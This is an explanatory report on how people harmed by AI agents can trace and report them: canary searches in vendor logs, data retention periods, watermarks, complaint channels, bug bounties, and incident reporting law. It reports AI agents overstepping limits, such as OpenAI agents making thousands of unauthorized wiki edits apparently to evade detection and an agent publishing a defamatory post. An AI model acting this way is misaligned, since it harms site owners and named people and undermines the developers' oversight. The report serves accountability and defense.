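### How many wrong accounts a search returns

A false-match rate of 1.5% sounds low, but the vendor applies it to everyone who was using the model at the time. If 10,000 sessions were active in the window and one of them belonged to the agent, the search would return about

9,999 × 0.015 ≈ 150

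wrong candidates beside the right one. A candidate picked at random from the list would have a 0.6% chance of being the agent's session. The search could also miss the agent altogether, as it did with 3.6% of marked conversations.

| Search | Marked sessions found | False-match rate | Wrong candidates among 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, 3 of 5 properties | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
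| Conversations, 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
| Web pages, 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Web pages, 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 23 |
| Cyber sessions, 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |
| Random exact string, no filtering | 100% | Practically zero | Practically none by chance |

The ranking is of limited help because, under the three-of-five rule, a candidate can only score three, four or five, so many will tie. The figure of 10,000 may also be low for a large vendor, since Chocron and colleagues write of millions of concurrent sessions. With a million sessions in the window, even the table's strictest rule for conversations would return about 2,000 wrong candidates.

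The authority could plant a fresh set of properties the next day and keep only the accounts that match both times. If the two days' false matches were independent and each account had one session a day, 10,000 accounts would yield about two wrong candidates instead of 150, and the right account would remain 93% of the time. In practice the errors would be related. For example, a company that handles thousands of wordy customer emails would match on both days because of the volume of its text.

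A long random string avoids this problem because two sessions will practically never contain the same one by accident. However, an exact match shows only that a session read the string, not that it did the harm. If the canary is on a public page, a stranger's assistant may summarise that page during the same few minutes, and the match could then implicate the wrong account. Chocron and colleagues argue that a badly placed canary merely goes unread and implicates nobody, but that is true only if no other agent comes across it. A private reply to the agent's email is safer than a note on the wiki's front page.

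Semantic canaries therefore work best for narrowing a huge search to a list that the vendor's staff can check. A reviewer reading the 150 candidates will soon notice which one has been creating pages on a bird wiki, because the session contains the wiki's address and the page titles. But the vendor could have searched for those exact strings in the first place.

### Text the agent has already read

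Under the paper's definition, any piece of the agent's input can be a lexical canary if it is long enough and unique within the search window, even if nobody planted it. If the bird wiki's owner wrote to DataHelper on Monday evening and it answered, her message may qualify. A full sentence that names the pages and the marsh warbler article they replaced is probably unique, while "Please stop" would turn up in many other sessions.

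Shambaugh had such a text in February. MJ Rathbun replied in the discussion where he had closed its proposal, so his comment had very likely reached the model. GitHub showed when he posted the comment and when the agent replied. An authority would have had to send the comment to each of the operator's vendors, since only the one in use at that moment would have received it. Other people's agents might also have read the public discussion, but few would have done so in the short time before the reply.

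The text an agent posts may be even more useful than the text it reads. The protocol searches only the model's input, but Chocron and colleagues assume that the log also holds the output. A vendor could search the minutes before an unwanted page appeared on the wiki for the page's opening paragraph. Nobody could have read the page yet, so a session containing that paragraph almost certainly belongs to whoever wrote or supplied it. The search would fail if the harness changed the wording before posting, and it would reveal little if the agent had copied a public document that others were reading.

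Both kinds of search depend on what the bystander has kept. Before she deletes anything, the owner of the bird wiki should save the exact text of the pages, her own messages and the relevant times. A screenshot is a poor substitute because somebody has to retype the text and may get a character wrong.

### How long vendors keep the text

The vendor must still have the log when the request arrives. When a program calls OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default keeps the prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the period is 55 days for programs that call Google's models through the Gemini API.

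Anthropic's published descriptions of how long it keeps API data aren't quite consistent. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days. According to *API and data retention*, it doesn't retain conversations by default, except those with "Covered Models", its most capable models, which require 30 days of retention. Both could be accurate, because "within 30 days" is only an upper limit, but a bystander can't count on the logs lasting a month.

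The same model can also fall under different rules when a customer rents it through a cloud company. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company handles the data, so a request to Anthropic alone might miss the session. Google may log prompts to its own ordinary models on Google Cloud only after a classifier has detected suspicious activity, and by default it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement.

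| Service | Text available for a search by default | Longest normal period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and responses | 30 days |
| Claude API, most models | Uncertain, possibly none | 30 days |
| Claude API, Mythos and Fable models | Prompts and responses | 30 days |
| Gemini API | Prompts, added context and responses | 55 days |
| Google's ordinary models on Google Cloud | Prompts, if a classifier raised an alarm | 90 days |
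| Claude Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models on Google Cloud | Prompts and responses | 30 days |

The last known edits on DseWiki date from 2 July 2026, and the researchers published their report 64 days later. If a paying customer had run those agents, every default retention period in the table for unflagged text would have expired by then. A request in early June, when the moderator first noticed the pages, would have been in time for most of these services.

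Vendors keep some material longer. Anthropic retains conversations for up to two years if its classifiers flag them as violations of its usage policy. This is unlikely to help the owner of the bird wiki, because notes about hospital spending don't look like a violation. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years, but the scores don't contain the text needed for a canary search. OpenAI makes a more promising exception for data that it reasonably needs to protect a third party from harm. A bystander should therefore first ask the vendor to preserve the relevant logs, and leave the question of who may see them for later.

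Many businesses don't want vendors to keep their data, and OpenAI and Anthropic both offer zero data retention to approved customers. Under that arrangement, the vendor normally doesn't store prompts or responses after answering a request, though Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. A bank's or hospital's agent is therefore more likely to leave no prompts or responses to search than an agent run by an OpenClaw hobbyist, who probably has an ordinary account with standard retention.

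From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of retention for its Covered Models, even for customers with zero-retention arrangements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic then loosened its rule. Techzine reported that business customers would be able to keep the 30 days of data on their own cloud infrastructure, and Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) described a new system that should eventually give them the privacy of zero retention. Anthropic's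 API documentation still lists the 30-day requirement for these models and for the later Fable 5.2, unless the company expressly authorises an exception.

These privacy systems could defeat a canary search even where the text still exists. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which tells OpenAI what type of activity an alert concerns and how severe it is but doesn't let its staff read the text. An automated system could in principle search for a canary in the same way and return only a yes or no. But the customer is the operator the authority is trying to find, and a customer who controls the storage might notice the search or delete the evidence first. Chocron and colleagues' protocol requires the vendor to keep each request confidential from the operator.

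Keeping all users' logs for longer would make searches easier, but vendors would also hold more medical questions, business plans and private letters that others could steal or demand. It seems better to keep the normal retention periods short and have vendors preserve a few minutes of logs when they receive a credible report. That requires a quick way to submit reports.

### Who may ask, and what an empty result means

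A tool that finds the account behind an agent could also identify people who use an AI assistant to read a text. A government could put a unique sentence on a dissident's website and ask vendors which users' assistants had summarised it. A stalker could do the same with an email to someone who had moved away. Chocron and colleagues therefore don't let bystanders query vendors directly. Requests would come from an authority, which the vendor would authenticate. The vendor would also limit and record the authority's requests, and review the results before acting on them.

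These safeguards are necessary, but they mean the owner of the bird wiki needs someone else to take up her case. The police might not open a case about three hundred wiki pages. A hosting company's abuse team is more likely to help, but vendors would have to accept it as an authority. The vendor also has to be willing to spend staff time on a stranger's complaint against a paying customer. If the match relies on semantic canaries, the vendor should only preserve the logs and investigate further, because most of the candidate accounts will belong to innocent people.

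Exact searches take a vendor little work. Chocron and colleagues found that search time grew in proportion to the number of documents, although they tested no more than 13,000. Semantic searches need classifiers for every property on the list. If an authority writes a new list for each incident, the vendor may have to train new classifiers before the logs expire. A standard list would avoid that delay, but operators could learn it and prepare their filters.

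Even a correct match may lead only to an intermediary. If a company builds a product on a vendor's model and serves thousands of users through one account, the vendor will find the company, which then has to search its own records for the user. If the company has kept no records, it can't identify the user this way.

An empty result doesn't clear a vendor or its customers. The agent may not have read the canary, a summary may have left it out, or the log may have expired. The operator may use a vendor that the authority didn't ask, or run an open-weight model at home. The authority can rule out some of these explanations by trying again with the canary in a more prominent place, but it can't rule out a model run at home.

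### Why watermarks and model fingerprints don't name an account

Watermarks seem to offer a simpler solution, since the bystander already has text that the agent wrote. In the best-known method, the vendor's software splits the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each word and makes green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector that has the lists can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-word text without a watermark should contain about 100 green words, give or take seven. A text with 140 would almost certainly carry the watermark.

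A watermark shows at best which model wrote the text. Everyone who uses the model gets the same watermark, so it can't distinguish the account behind the bird wiki pages from others. Paraphrasing can also erase it. Newer watermarks mark the meaning instead of the individual words and survive paraphrasing better, but they still identify only the model.

A vendor could give each account its own lists, but the detector would then have to compare the text with every account's lists, and the base-rate problem would return. With a million accounts and a false-match rate of one in a million, each search would still falsely match about one innocent customer on average. Short posts would be even harder to match reliably, because they contain too few words for a clear count.

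Model fingerprints also can't distinguish between two customers who use the same model. This is true both of methods that build a persistent signal into the model and of those that identify it by how it answers carefully chosen questions. As Chocron and colleagues point out, accounts exist only in the vendor's records, so the authority needs something that the vendor can look up there. A canary meets this need because it passes from the outside world into the vendor's log.

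Both methods can still help a bystander decide whom to contact. If DataHelper answers messages, somebody with the right tools could send it test questions and perhaps learn that it runs on a Claude model. The wiki's hosting company could then start by asking Anthropic and the cloud providers that offer Claude, while they may still have the logs.

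## Complaints to hosts, platforms and model developers

Until vendors agree to search their logs for outsiders, the owner of the bird wiki has to use companies' existing complaint channels. Suppose DataHelper has also posted its hospital notes as comments on GitHub, in the project where she keeps the wiki's templates. She can now write to three companies: the cloud company whose address is in her log, GitHub, and the model's developer, if she can identify it.

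She can send all three nearly the same complaint. It should contain the exact text of a few pages, the account names, the network address, and the time of each edit with its time zone. Links help only while the pages exist, so she should attach copies of anything she has deleted. She should also ask each company to preserve its records and to tell her what it finds, because if she asks only for the edits to stop, a company can block one account and close the case.

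### The cloud company's abuse address

Many networks take complaints at a mailbox called "abuse". *Mailbox Names* (Crocker, 1997), an internet specification also known as RFC 2142, formalises this and similar conventions. An organisation that offers a service is supposed to support the matching mailbox and deliver its mail to an appropriate person.

The wiki's owner can usually find an abuse contact without guessing the domain, by looking up the network address in her log. Regional registries record which organisation holds each block of addresses, and anyone can search these records. RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, checks at least once a year that the abuse contacts accept mail, but not that anyone answers it.

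The cloud company needs the IP address and the exact minute because it moves addresses from one customer to another. It can then check who rented the machine and perhaps whether the machine contacted her site at that time. Encryption usually hides the edits from the company, so someone has to open the wiki or her attachments to see what she is complaining about. The company can then suspend the machine, ask the customer to explain, or only forward the complaint.

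If the cloud company forwards a bystander's complaint to the operator, that may be enough when he hasn't noticed what his agent is doing. But a hostile operator gets a warning, time to delete the harness's records, and whatever the bystander wrote about herself. In both cases the model developer probably learns nothing, because the complaint stops with the customer. The cloud company's traffic records could show that the agent's machine was connecting to a model vendor, but the company has little reason to check them unless the bystander asks.

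Forwarding complaints might have worked very well for DseWiki. Nearly all the suspicious edits came from Microsoft's cloud, and the customer was presumably OpenAI. If Microsoft had forwarded a complaint in early June, it could have reached the developer, the vendor and the operator at the same time.

Some complaints never reach a person. Adrien de Beaupré, a SANS Institute security instructor, warned in an old note that abuse addresses attract spam and can quickly overwhelm the staff who read them. He recommended an automated process for busy mailboxes but acknowledged that it might cause staff to miss important mail. A spam filter might discard a complaint about three hundred junk pages because it has samples of the junk pasted in.

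### GitHub and the human behind a machine account

GitHub needs links to the comments and a reason why they break its rules. The obvious reason is spam, but the way the account was created may also break the rules. GitHub's terms of service, as of 25 May 2026, allow only humans to create accounts, so an agent that signs itself up violates them. GitHub permits machine accounts, which perform only automated tasks, but an individual human must set one up, accept the terms, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for its actions. Several people may direct the account, but its owner remains responsible.

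GitHub's account records are a weak registry of responsible humans. For a free personal account, GitHub requires only an email address, not a real name. It requires more from paying customers and from anyone who signs up on behalf of a company. Unlike the bird wiki's owner, GitHub's staff can compare the sign-up details and login addresses with those of other accounts, but they may still find only a throwaway mailbox.

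The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that MJ Rathbun was still active on GitHub in February, after the attack on Shambaugh, and that nobody had claimed it. GitHub's current terms require such an account to have a human who is responsible for it. GitHub could write to the registered address, ask the owner to confirm that they control the agent, and suspend the account if nobody answers. A bystander could reasonably request this without asking for the owner's name.

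GitHub may also hold evidence that outsiders can't see, such as agent instructions that an operator keeps in a private repository. GitHub's staff may open a private repository without the owner's consent only in certain circumstances, such as for security purposes or to comply with the law. An intrusion or a credible threat might justify this, but a complaint about junk comments is unlikely to.

GitHub can remove the comments or close the account, and victims usually want this done quickly. But removal can also take the evidence out of public view before the model's developer has seen it. Shambaugh could chart MJ Rathbun's activity only because the account was still public. GitHub could meet both needs by hiding the posts and keeping a copy with the original timestamps. It would still have to know which developer to tell, and it can do little more than guess unless the account names its model.

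### What the model developers accept

Among hosts, platforms and model developers, only the developer could change how the model behaves for everyone. The developer is also the hardest to reach with a bystander's complaint about an agent, because most reporting forms are designed for complaints about what a chatbot wrote in a chat.

People can use OpenAI's *Report Content* form to report possible policy violations or illegal content. As of 4 June 2026, OpenAI asked for links "where available" and warned that it might be unable to act without enough information. The reporter should receive an acknowledgement. OpenAI promises to notify the content's owner if it takes action, but does not promise to notify the reporter.

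On 21 July, OpenAI's help page listed conversations, shared links, custom versions of ChatGPT, advertisements, ChatGPT Sites and forum posts as things people could report. An agent's edits to somebody else's website weren't on the list. The wiki's owner could still describe the edits in the general form's space for additional information.

Her report should begin by explaining that she owns the site and is reporting an agent that edited it. OpenAI's Model Quality team may review reported domains and apply filters so that ChatGPT doesn't rely on unreliable sources. The hospital pages are on the bird wiki's own domain, so a reviewer who misread the complaint could conclude that the wiki itself was the problem.

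As of 7 August 2026, Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* invites both users and members of the public to report content that another user shares publicly or that they receive in a Claude output. A page that a Claude agent posts on a wiki arguably counts as publicly shared content, but the detailed instructions deal with shared conversations and Claude's answers. Anthropic also accepts safety reports by email and asks for enough detail for its staff to replicate the problem. The owner of the bird wiki can't supply that, because she has neither the agent's instructions nor its tools.

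A site owner can also ask Anthropic to block one of her pages from appearing in Claude's answers if she proves that she owns the address, for example with a receipt for the domain. The block wouldn't prevent an agent from editing the page.

Anthropic's other addresses serve narrower purposes. As of 16 September 2025, Anthropic described its "usersafety" mailbox as the place to report erroneous, biased or offensive responses from Claude. As of 25 May 2025, its *Online Safety Contacts* page listed one address reserved for government officials and another for users in the EU. Either page may have changed since. By 1 May 2026, Anthropic's *Safeguards* help collection included an article on using agents in line with the company's usage policy. A bystander could cite that policy in a complaint, though the article is written for people who run agents.

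Google separates security problems from complaints about content. When it launched a bug bounty for its AI products in October 2025, it offered rewards for attacks that make an AI system change a victim's account or data. It directed complaints about what a model writes to the feedback tools inside each product, but someone who receives an agent's email doesn't see those tools.

| Question | OpenAI's content form | Anthropic's content forms | Anthropic's safety email |
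|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the instructions | 4 June 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 |
| Can someone without an account file? | Apparently, since OpenAI mentions no account requirement | Yes | Apparently |
| What should the report contain? | Links to the content, where available | Content from a Claude output or a shared conversation | Enough detail to replicate the problem |
| Is an agent's action on another site a listed category? | No | No | No |
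| Does the company promise a reply? | A notice of receipt | No | No |

*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, provides some evidence on how well the OpenAI form has worked. In September 2025, the campaign group used the account of a fictitious 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT. Within two weeks it had received one reply, which came after seven days and didn't identify the report it was about. All 20 reports came from one account, so this is closer to a single test than to twenty. OpenAI may also have read reports that it didn't answer, and may have improved the process since. But the result is a good reason for bystanders to keep their own copy of each complaint and to number it in the first line.

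### Complaints about a user and complaints about a model

A developer that receives a complaint from the bird wiki's owner can treat it as a report of misuse or of bad behaviour by its model. Misuse has an established remedy. OpenAI's reviewers examine flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and patterns over time, and the company aims to revoke access immediately when it finds an offence that merits a ban. But the reviewers first need the conversation, which the wiki's owner can't provide.

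The remedy also assumes that the user did something wrong. DataHelper's operator may have asked only for a summary of hospital spending, and the agent may have stored its notes on a wiki without being told to. In that case, a ban would punish someone who broke no rule, and the same model would keep doing this for other customers. If the reviewers clear the user and close the case, the people who study the model may never hear about it.

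OpenAI treated the DseWiki episode as misalignment. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, a spokesperson said that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment across training, evaluation and deployment. On 16 September 2026 the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it tracks, investigates and discloses such behaviour. Bystanders would benefit from a matching form for incoming reports, with a category such as "an AI agent did something on my site or account" and a route to the people who research misalignment. The misuse team could receive the same report, since nobody can tell at the start whether the problem is misalignment or misuse.

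### Security contacts and bug bounties

A bystander who finds no suitable content form may try the company's security team, whose contact details may be listed in a file called security.txt. *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (Foudil and Shafranovich, RFC 9116, 2022) defines this as a small text file at a fixed location on a company's website. The file must include a contact and an expiry date, and may link to the company's disclosure policy. RFC 9116 is informational, so no company has to adopt it.

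Foudil and Shafranovich wrote security.txt for researchers who discover vulnerabilities. A researcher already knows whose website has the flaw and looks for the file there. The bird wiki's owner doesn't know whose website to check, because the agent came to her. Agents have no established equivalent, though the proposed Signature Agent Card, which has an optional contacts field, comes closest. Publishing a security.txt file on the bird wiki wouldn't help either, except perhaps by giving a developer who wanted to warn her a way to reach her.

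Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, have begun to include the behaviour of agents. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that pose a meaningful risk of abuse or harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. These include cases where someone manipulates ChatGPT Agent into harmful actions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time, and any victim account must be the researcher's own test account.

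These conditions are sensible for researchers, since they keep people from experimenting on strangers and OpenAI from investigating flukes. But they exclude the wiki's owner, because her site was actually harmed and she can't run the agent again. The 50% threshold would also rule out much of the behaviour that matters most to bystanders. If an agent misbehaves in one session out of a thousand, a researcher will seldom reproduce it, yet a million sessions would produce about a thousand incidents.

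OpenAI's page *How can I report fraud or suspicious activity?* is for urgent reports from ordinary people. As of 17 August 2026, it told account holders to change their password, log out of all devices and replace any access key that might have leaked. This could help an operator if someone else is using their stolen key to run an agent, but a bystander without an OpenAI account can't take these steps.

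### Why three complaints may not add up to an answer

Even if all three companies respond, each can decide that its own part is too minor to pursue. The cloud company knows which customer rented the machine, but sees only that the customer contacted a small website. GitHub knows an email address and sees a handful of off-topic comments. The vendor, if she picked the right one, may have the session that produced the text, but sees only somebody asking about hospital spending. The case looks more serious to anyone who has all three records.

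The companies are unlikely to combine their records on their own. OpenAI promises to keep reports made through its content form confidential between itself and the reporter. This protects the wiki's owner from an angry operator, but it would also give OpenAI a reason not to forward her complaint if the model turned out to be Anthropic's. She could solve this by stating in the complaint that the recipient may share it with other companies involved. She could also list everyone she has written to, with the case numbers, so that anyone who wants to compare records knows where to ask.

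Finding the session is difficult even for a developer that wants to help. OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for unauthorised activity by its own agents, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Anthropic scanned 141,000 transcripts for similar incidents and still missed one because it relied on an AI agent for the search, ITPro explains. These were broad searches for bad behaviour. A complaint that quotes an exact sentence and gives the minute it appeared offers the developer a much better place to start than a complaint that an AI has "spammed my website", which contains almost nothing to search for.

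The wiki's owner should write to every plausible recipient on the first day, even though some of them will turn out to have had nothing to do with the incident. If she waits for one company to reply before writing to the next, the evidence may be deleted in the meantime. For example, if she allows the cloud company two weeks and then the first vendor another two, she will write to the second vendor on day 28. If that vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, its staff will have two days to read her message and find the session.

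### Standard flaw reports and a shared place to send them

Researchers who find flaws in AI systems have run into some of the same obstacles. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed adopting coordinated disclosure, the norm in software security. The finder tells the company privately, the company has time to fix the flaw, and then the finder may publish it. They want a standard form for AI flaws, reporting programmes that cover more than security bugs and protect researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure that distributes each report to everyone it concerns. They argue for sharing reports because flaws often transfer between systems. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules) may work on several companies' models, so reporting it to only one leaves the others exposed.

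The form would only partly serve bystanders. A researcher can enter the system, its version and the session in which the flaw appeared, but the bird wiki's owner knows none of these. Longpre and colleagues do include fields for real-world events, such as the harm and the reporter's relationship to what happened, so someone who wasn't testing a system can still describe the event. Such a person should have to provide only the text and the time, not the name of the system. Otherwise, staff would be most likely to reject reports as incomplete when they come from the people least able to identify an agent.

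Legal protection matters much less to someone who only received an agent's messages. It might matter a little if she sends the agent test questions to learn which model it uses.

Shared intake is the more valuable proposal for bystanders. Longpre and colleagues want reports to reach several companies because several may have the same flaw, but shared intake would also help the wiki's owner, who needs to reach several because she doesn't know which one served the model. A single office could accept her complaint, check that it contains a usable sentence and time, and ask every participating vendor to search for them. That office could also act as the authority that Chocron and colleagues' protocol requires, so she wouldn't have to persuade a police force or a hosting company to take up her case.

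A vendor might object that it would spend most of its time searching for other companies' agents, since if ten vendors search for one responsible account, nine will find nothing. But exact text searches take little computing power, and the intake office can reject complaints that are too vague to search for. Sorting the complaints would probably be more work, because once reporting becomes easy, people will also submit ordinary spam, quarrels with real humans and complaints written by other agents. The office would need staff for this. The companies whose models cause the complaints are the obvious candidates to fund them, but an office that depends on their money may be reluctant to press them for answers.

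Privacy is a stronger objection. Someone who received an agent's message about their illness may not want ten vendors to read it. The office could send the vendors one distinctive sentence and the time of the message, and release the rest only to a vendor that finds a match. Like a registry, it should also keep the account holder's name from the complainant.

The usual coordinated disclosure timetable would need to change as well. Security researchers often give a company 90 days before they publish, which works because the flawed code is still there to examine when the period ends. After 90 days, the vendor's log of an ordinary session will normally be gone, and the model may reproduce the behaviour too rarely for anyone to see it again. On the day a complaint arrives, the office would have to ask the vendor to preserve the logs, then judge the merits afterwards.

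## Reports to authorities and public incident databases

If no company answers her complaints, the owner of the bird wiki can report the harm to a public authority, an incident database or a hotline. Several of these accept reports from people who can't name the AI system, but it is much less certain that her report would reach the model's developer.

Governments have only recently begun to require incident reports about general-purpose AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists four jurisdictions with such rules as of November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. China requires companies to open reporting channels for their own users, which is little help to a bystander who never used the product. California and the EU let outsiders contact an authority directly.

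### California's narrow definition of an incident

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to take reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where both can file confidentially. The law calls for a report to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, but it does not call for the model's name.

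The last two items are still hard for a bystander. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Someone who doesn't know which model was involved can't show that its training passed that threshold, or tell whether a company was using it internally. In June, the moderator of DseWiki could only have guessed that OpenAI was running the agents itself, which later turned out to be true.

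Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

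A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

A defamatory post like the one MJ Rathbun wrote about Shambaugh falls far short of this, and so does a vandalised wiki. For the damage to DseWiki to reach a billion dollars, each of the 15,000 edits would have had to do about $67,000 of it. The fourth kind of event comes closest to covering the wiki case, because it requires no injury and the agents were getting around restrictions that OpenAI had set. But only OpenAI's transcripts could show whether the agents deceived OpenAI, as opposed to the wiki's administrator, and someone would still have to connect notes about statistics with a catastrophe.

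The Office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so even a bystander's report that qualifies may go unreviewed. The Office can forward reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but not to developers. The full section, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, also exempts the reports from California's public records law and requires the Office to publish anonymised totals once a year. The first totals are due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. They cover only incidents that the Office has reviewed, so a bystander's unreviewed report would not be counted.

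A less prominent part of SB 53 may help her more. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a way for a natural person to contact the developer. The law sets no minimum level of harm for using this channel, but it doesn't require the developer to reply.

### Serious incidents and complaints under the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats the duty to report incidents separately from the right to complain. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with the law. Article 55 places a similar duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, who report to the European Commission's AI Office. Both duties fall on companies, so bystanders can't file reports under either article.

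An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. This definition is broader than California's because it has no billion-dollar threshold for property damage and also covers breaches of fundamental rights.

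The defamatory post might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights. EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and an agent that invents accusations against a named person arguably violates it. But Article 73 would seldom apply, because an agent that proposes code changes is not normally a high-risk system, and the amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 55 is more promising, but the developer has to learn of the post before it can report it. The wiki is a weaker case because its owner spent a weekend deleting pages, which few people would call serious harm to property.

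She can file a complaint herself under Article 85, which allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority. She doesn't have to be a customer or name the model. But the complaint must concern an infringement of the Act, and neither defamation nor vandalism is one in itself. The most likely infringement is a breach of Article 50, which requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. She would therefore have a better case if DataHelper had sent her a single email posing as a human than if it had announced that it was an AI and added three thousand pages.

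The authority can demand information from companies, which she can't, and it must take complaints into account in its work. But the Act doesn't guarantee her an investigation, and the authority still has to know which company to ask. The only company in her server log is the cloud company, which may have had no part in providing the AI system.

### What the Commission has done about DseWiki

There is very little evidence that the Commission has acted on the DseWiki events. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, includes the sentence "The EU is investigating". The entry indicates that a machine wrote its summary, and the sentence gives no date, legal basis or institution. It could refer to a formal investigation or to an official who told a reporter that Brussels was looking into the matter. Without a statement from the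 Commission, the claim remains unconfirmed.

Investigators would also have to determine whether the AI Act covers the agents' activity. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents were apparently doing internal work on other people's live websites, so lawyers could argue for or against the exemption.

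### How the AI Incident Database files an unknown model

A bystander can get a case recorded in a public incident database without meeting a legal threshold or first identifying the agent's deployer or model. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors review them. Its entry on the MJ Rathbun case, *Incident 1373*, attributed the agent to an "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" as of June 2026 and listed an "Unknown large language model" among the systems involved.

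Other parts of the entry are less careful. It lists the agent, MJ Rathbun, as a second deployer of itself, the social network Moltbook as one of the developers, and the charting library matplotlib as one of the implicated AI systems. A company searching the database for its own models would miss the case, but a search for matplotlib as an implicated AI system would return it.

Four of the six reports attached to the entry are Shambaugh's own blog posts. The others are an article in The Register and Ars Technica's retraction of its story with the invented quotations. The entry is also labeled "Responded", apparently because Ars Technica's staff made a statement about the retraction. The label does not mean that an AI company replied.

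So the database had little to work with beyond what the victim had published, partly because it is designed for incidents that have already been reported elsewhere. The bird wiki's owner would have to interest a journalist or publish her own account, which was evidently enough in Shambaugh's case. An incident needs no outside report if it is a "variant", meaning that it has the same causes, harms and AI system as one already in the database. Her three hundred pages look very much like a variant of DseWiki, but to file them as one, she would have to claim that the same AI system was responsible, which she doesn't know.

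### Three OECD entries and two wrong years

The OECD's monitor groups news articles into incidents and publishes machine-written summaries of them. In early September 2026 it had three entries on DseWiki. One mentioned an EU investigation, and the other two were titled *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination*.

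| Entry | Date in the summary | Amount of activity | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "…to Evade Detection" | "starting May 2023" | Over 15,000 edits | General public |
| "…for Covert Coordination" | "spring 2024" | Over 15,000 edits | General public |
| "…Unauthorized Takeover…" | None | More than 18,000 messages | Business |

Both years are wrong. The edits began in May 2026, and Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026), published on 8 September, also places them "earlier this year". The summaries give the right season, so most likely the news articles gave a month without a year and the software added the year. The OECD may have corrected the entries since, and it warns that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views.

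A wrong year is a serious fault in a record meant to help people find a cause. A developer relying on the first entry would look for logs from 2023, which it would have deleted long ago, and for a model it no longer runs. A researcher counting incidents by year would find one in 2023, another in 2024 and none in 2026, when the agents were active. The third entry also combines the wiki incident with the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI maintains was unrelated. Its machine-written reasoning describes the wiki as a "critical online infrastructure". That phrase is too strong for a largely dormant site for programmers, and it matters because serious disruption of critical infrastructure is grounds for a mandatory report under the AI Act.

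Even an accurate entry shows a developer only that something happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that incident databases don't systematically record what an investigator needs to identify causes. Because companies contribute voluntarily, the entries usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts. In a bystander's case, the developer or vendor may already have that text and need only a way to find it. An exact sentence from the agent and the minute it appeared would help, but the entries on MJ Rathbun and DseWiki have no fields for them. A developer has to follow the links and hope that the blog post or news article quotes the agent word for word.

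The databases are also incomplete. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, write that the AI Incident Database and the OECD collect mainly incidents reported by the media, which are probably a small fraction of the total. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that such databases depend on volunteer data entry and irregular donations. The volunteers can't fairly be blamed for not pursuing model developers on behalf of strangers. Wei and Heim attribute the databases' weakness to a lack of support from industry and government, and note that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

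### Hotlines for agents and for people

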